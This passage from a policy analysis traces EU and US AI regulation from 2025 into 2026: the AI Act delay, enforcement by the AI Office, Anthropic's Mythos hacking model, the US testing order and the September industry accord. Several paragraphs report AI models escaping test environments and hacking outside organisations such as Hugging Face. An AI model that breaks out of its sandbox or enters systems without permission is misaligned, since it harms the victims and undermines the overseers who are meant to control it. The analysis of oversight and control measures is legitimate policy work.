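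National governments were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, which they were due to do by the previous August, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026 but were still a draft when the amendment appeared in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The problem was real, but the institutions that cited it had partly caused it.

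Late standards explain well which duties the EU delayed. It postponed those that depended on missing standards but not those on general-purpose models, for which the code of practice was ready. The Commission's original proposal also tied the starting dates to the arrival of standards, which suggests that the missing standards were not just an excuse.

Missing standards don't explain everything in the amendment. They were no reason to loosen the duty, already in force, to ensure that staff understand AI, or to move machinery into a different law. They also had nothing to do with the liability directive.

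### Investment, lobbying and American pressure

Von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay, so a change of leadership is not a good explanation for its shift. But the European Parliament moved to the right in the 2024 elections, which probably made the amendment easier to pass.

Worry about productivity and investment predated Trump's return, since von der Leyen had commissioned Draghi's report more than a year earlier. That worry explains why the Commission was looking for rules to cut, including many unrelated to AI, but not why it chose to delay the high-risk rules. If officials had mainly wanted to help European AI developers like Mistral, they would have had more reason to postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

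Draghi and the executives both described Europe as falling behind in a global contest. Americans who made this argument saw China as the rival, but the Europeans were at least as concerned about the United States, which had ten times the EU's share of start-up funding.

Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than in 2023. Until the July letter, most of the pressure against the AI Act had come from large American companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The European executives asked for two pauses and got one, which delayed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months instead of the 24 they had requested. Poland and the Czech Republic had already raised the idea of a pause a month before the letter, and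 the Commission had said it might agree.

The treatment of machinery is better evidence of influence. It was not in the Commission's proposal, so it was added during the negotiations, which include national governments. AI Law Wiki attributes it to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is a weak source, but Germany is a major maker of industrial machines, so it had an obvious interest in the change.

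National governments also asked for the wider delay. France and Germany jointly called for a 12-month postponement of the high-risk rules on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission published its proposal. The call came too late to shape the text, but it showed that the proposal would have powerful support in the Council. Both countries had also opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023. Governments that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities had another reason to want more time.

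The United States pressed the EU hard over its digital rules, but mainly over its laws on online content and on competition in digital markets rather than the AI Act. The US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice in April 2025, and in August Trump again threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Five days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in EU digital rules.

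American pressure does not seem to have determined the changes to the AI Act. The duties on general-purpose models began on time, even though most of the leading models are American, and Parliament and the Council gave the Commission more power over AI built into the largest online platforms, many of which are also American. American threats may have made concessions on these points harder, because European politicians did not want to appear to be taking orders from Washington. But the delay to the rules on high-risk AI also benefited American companies, and Trump's tariffs may have made the Commission keener to help industry.

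The withdrawal and the delay need more than one explanation. Concern about competitiveness put the AI Act on the list of laws to loosen, and late standards probably determined which part the EU postponed. National governments and European manufacturers then won some exceptions. If the standards had been ready in 2025, the same governments and companies would still have asked for a pause, but the Commission would have had much less reason to change the answer it gave in July.

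### The rules that stayed

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Companies had been subject to these duties for a year, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them before that date (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The office can now demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

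The Commission has few people to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff. The Commission had estimated that the additional supervision in its Digital Omnibus proposal would need 53 posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing employees.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

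In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). If the Commission had granted the pause that the 46 executives requested, the duties on general-purpose models would not have begun until August 2027, and the office could not yet have enforced them against either company.

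## Why some federal oversight returned in 2026

The Trump administration also moved back towards overseeing frontier models in 2026, although it had no law like the EU's to enforce. In April, Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. By May, White House officials were discussing testing such models before release, and in June Trump signed an order that let companies volunteer for tests. Because Trump was still president, the rivalry with China continued and AI companies were still lobbying hard, the episode helps test the explanations for the earlier reversals.

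### Claude Mythos Preview

According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The model could also combine several flaws into one attack.

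Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so it matters who gets the model first. Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to Mythos, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon restricted a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in much the same way. Federal agencies had to seek access to Mythos along with private companies around the world. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what the model could do to banks.

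### Testing agreements and talk of licensing

On 5 May CAISI, the government's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, under Biden, and had renegotiated them to suit Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI can test these companies' models before release and keep studying them afterwards.

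By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). It is unlikely to have done most of that work in the month after Anthropic's announcement, so testing had evidently continued while the administration was removing other safety measures. Mythos gave the testing more political importance.

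The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went much further, saying on Fox Business that officials were studying an order under which future models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, whereas Biden's order had only required companies to report their test results. Hassett's idea was closer to a suggestion from the Bletchley summit that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change "a 180", but feared that the administration wanted to use the tests as a political tool.

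### The order of 2 June

The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May and invited the heads of leading AI companies. Trump cancelled it at the last minute, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. Technology executives had opposed the draft, and so had David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March.

According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks secured a shorter testing period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's own deputy, also pushed for a sentence against licensing. The source may have given Sacks too much credit, because CSIS found that a leaked version of the May draft was already voluntary. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the draft and the final order nearly identical.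 The main difference, according to CSIS, was that the final order gave the government up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of 90.

Trump signed the order without a ceremony on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four main provisions on AI models and software flaws:

- Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
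- Developers could ask whether a model qualified, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and officials could choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.
- The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies shared newly found software flaws and coordinated repairs.

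The new threshold depends on what a model can do, so it can catch a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But it covers only hacking, and because the test is classified, outsiders can't judge whether officials have set the threshold sensibly.

The 30 days come before a developer shares the model with trusted partners, which may be long before the public can use it. If officials have not finished when the 30 days end, or disagree with the developer about how to fix a problem, the developer can go ahead anyway.

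Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That ended Hassett's proposal for now, but Congress could still create such a system, and officials could still use their powers under other laws.

The agencies responsible for this work had few people to do it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) put CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30, fewer than the 36 people evaluating models for the European Commission. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200 under Trump. Officials still seem to have met their deadline for the voluntary scheme. Goryachev reports on a personal blog that it was ready by early August and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part.

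### Was this a change of policy?

Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) said policy had returned to its starting point in 17 months. CSIS disagreed, concluding that "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, still had the advantage. Its main evidence was that most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

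CSIS has the better argument about the order's legal effect. Trump's order lets the government run its own tests if the company agrees, but it does not restore the reporting duty he had abolished. Officials may well learn more from these tests than they would from a company's report. The change from 2025 was also smaller than it looked, because Trump's AI Action Plan had already directed CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks.

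The order does show that the White House had started to treat a model's release as something the government should prepare for. The German Marshall Fund's phrase, "a small but meaningful shift", is probably the most accurate description of the order alone.

In a much more forceful step ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic had just released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public, along with a more restricted version, Mythos 5. Another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the models' limits on finding software flaws. The classified testing process was not yet running.

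The June directive was more coercive than anything in Biden's order, which suggests that the administration had some willingness to control AI. But officials acted without a published standard that other developers could follow. Anthropic also had reason to question their motives, because in February the Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that declaration an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute was connected to the directive.

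The June order gives companies the right to refuse testing. But a company deciding whether to volunteer a model would have to consider that the government had just shown it could restrict a model by other means.

### From "hoax" to accord

During the summer, AI systems themselves began to cause security incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

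In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could endanger humanity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. This was a new position for the head of a leading AI company, who in 2023 had warned the Senate against pausing American development.

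Trump was unmoved at first. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium on AI development (Roll Call 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). He also said he and Trump were summoning the industry's leaders to the White House.

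They met on 29 September. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" was the term that Trump, in an order announced the same day in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies agreed to take four steps:

1. Monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that break into other systems without anyone intending it.
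2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Give an independent committee of the board of directors the job of overseeing the work and receiving the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents.

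New evidence for that doubt came on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with its own auditors might have caught this, so the fourth step addresses a real weakness if companies carry it out properly.

### The accord and the promises of 2023

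The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House obtained in July 2023.

| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Models covered | Only those more powerful than any already released | Frontier models, in training and in use |
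| Main dangers named | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models that copy themselves | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, models that enter other systems unintentionally |
| Role of outsiders | Experts help to test models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Public information | A report on each major new model | None mentioned in press accounts |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |
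| Future law | The White House expected binding rules to follow | Laws "may make sense" over time |

The accord has stronger checks than the 2023 commitments, which made no one responsible for finding out whether a company kept its word. It seems weaker on openness, because the auditors report to the company's directors and the public may never learn what they find. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the accord's six companies.

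The White House's intentions had changed more since 2023 than the companies' promises had. In 2023 officials called voluntary commitments a bridge to government action, but in 2026 Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei, who had signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks, who still advised Trump, wrote that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

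### The bills in Congress

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass an AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner asked for unanimous consent and Ted Cruz objected. Unanimous consent is the quickest way to pass a bill, but a single objection blocks it, so the failed attempt gives little indication of how many senators supported the bill.

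There was no shortage of other proposals. Roll Call and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described several in mid-September:

| Sponsors | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), House | The FRONTIER Act: safety frameworks, outside audits and a power to halt dangerous models |
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
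| Lieu (D) and Moran (R), House | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns |
| Kennedy (R), Senate | A "kill switch" |
| Sanders (independent), Senate | A ban on superintelligence |
| Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D), Senate | Not yet public |

Senate negotiators were also considering a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

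The proposals were far more ambitious than anything the Senate had seriously considered in 2024, when its bipartisan working group left regulation to the committees. Several would have let officials stop a model. But senators and representatives had split their support among many bills, the Republican leaders of both chambers were in no hurry, and Trump opposed regulation. Hawley, who wanted a formal testing programme, said he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally. That may have made a law seem less urgent to other Republicans.

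### The task force and the midterms

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to study AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The other members include Vance, Bessent, the defence secretary and Sacks, and the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibilities, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The report is due around the start of February 2027.

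Like the June order, the task force gives security officials responsibility for much of AI policy. Lori Trahan had argued in September for a Commerce Department regulator that worked in public view instead of "inside the national security apparatus". Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for the general question of when a model is too dangerous to release.

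Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, which lets them decide which hearings to hold and which bills reach a vote. An AI law is still not guaranteed, because Republicans can block most bills in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Ted Lieu had already proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats took the House. Sponsors can reintroduce bills that lapse in January. After the election, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

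### Did voters ever want less regulation?

Polls give little sign that voters shared the government's turn against regulation. The German Marshall Fund reported in June 2026 that Americans had become more concerned about AI since 2021, and that nearly twice as many voters viewed it negatively as positively. CSIS wrote that Americans overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if this slowed innovation.

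In the Ipsos polls that Kraus used, American optimism about the benefits of AI products rose slightly between 2022 and 2024, but people can expect AI to be useful and still want rules for it. Trump's victory in 2024 doesn't show that voters wanted deregulation either. His party's platform promised to revoke Biden's AI order, but that was one promise among many in an election about other subjects.

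Voters may have wanted AI rules all along, but the government could ignore them in 2025, probably because few cared enough about AI to vote on it. That had changed by 2026, at least locally, as companies built data centres near people's homes. Voters rejected the data centres in almost every ballot measure on them.

The German Marshall Fund attributes the June order to both Mythos and the midterms. Mythos is the more convincing reason, because nearly all of the order is about hacking and network security, and it does nothing about jobs or data centres, which worried voters more directly. There was some political pressure for tests, since Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters had urged the president to vet AI models, but Trump did not make the tests compulsory.

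Electoral pressure is a more plausible explanation for the September accord. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to the Associated Press, and took place five weeks before the election. Because the agreement had no legal force, Trump could respond to those fears while still opposing regulation. But he had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, which he is unlikely to have done if he was mainly trying to reassure worried voters.

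### Why Mythos had a different effect from R1

DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Mythos both surprised people with their capabilities. R1 mattered mainly for the race with China, because it suggested that China had nearly caught up, and opponents of regulation could use that as an argument for moving faster. Mythos instead showed that a model could be used to attack banks, hospitals and government networks, and being ahead of China does not protect them from criminals who get hold of such a model.

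Anthropic developed the ability first and limited access to it, which gave American organisations some time to repair their software before others could attack it. Chinese models were only months behind, so that time was short. Rivalry with China, which people had used to argue against safety rules in 2025, could therefore support testing in 2026. Even someone who cared only about beating China had a good reason to want the government to see new models early.

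Mythos also alarmed powerful officials. Bessent, who was responsible for the financial system, became closely involved in the response. In 2025 the people asking for safety rules had mostly been researchers, campaigners and Democrats, and the administration had little reason to listen to them.

Sacks's departure may have helped oversight return. He left in March, Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by May a senior White House official was comparing AI models to drugs that need approval. Sacks opposed licensing and might have stopped the idea earlier if he had stayed. But his departure and the Mythos announcement came too close together to separate their effects, and he still helped to delay and weaken the order after he left.

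The industry was less united than before. Amodei wanted slower progress, and on 2 June OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A year earlier, the company had asked for an exemption from such laws. Voluntary tests also placed little burden on the leading developers, since most had already agreed to them. They had much more to lose from a 90-day wait, during which a competitor could release a better model.

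Competition with China still influenced the result. Trump gave America's lead as his reason for cancelling the first order, and Johnson cited it in arguing against a moratorium. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House did respond to Mythos, but concern about competition with China and the industry's objections helped keep that response voluntary and short.
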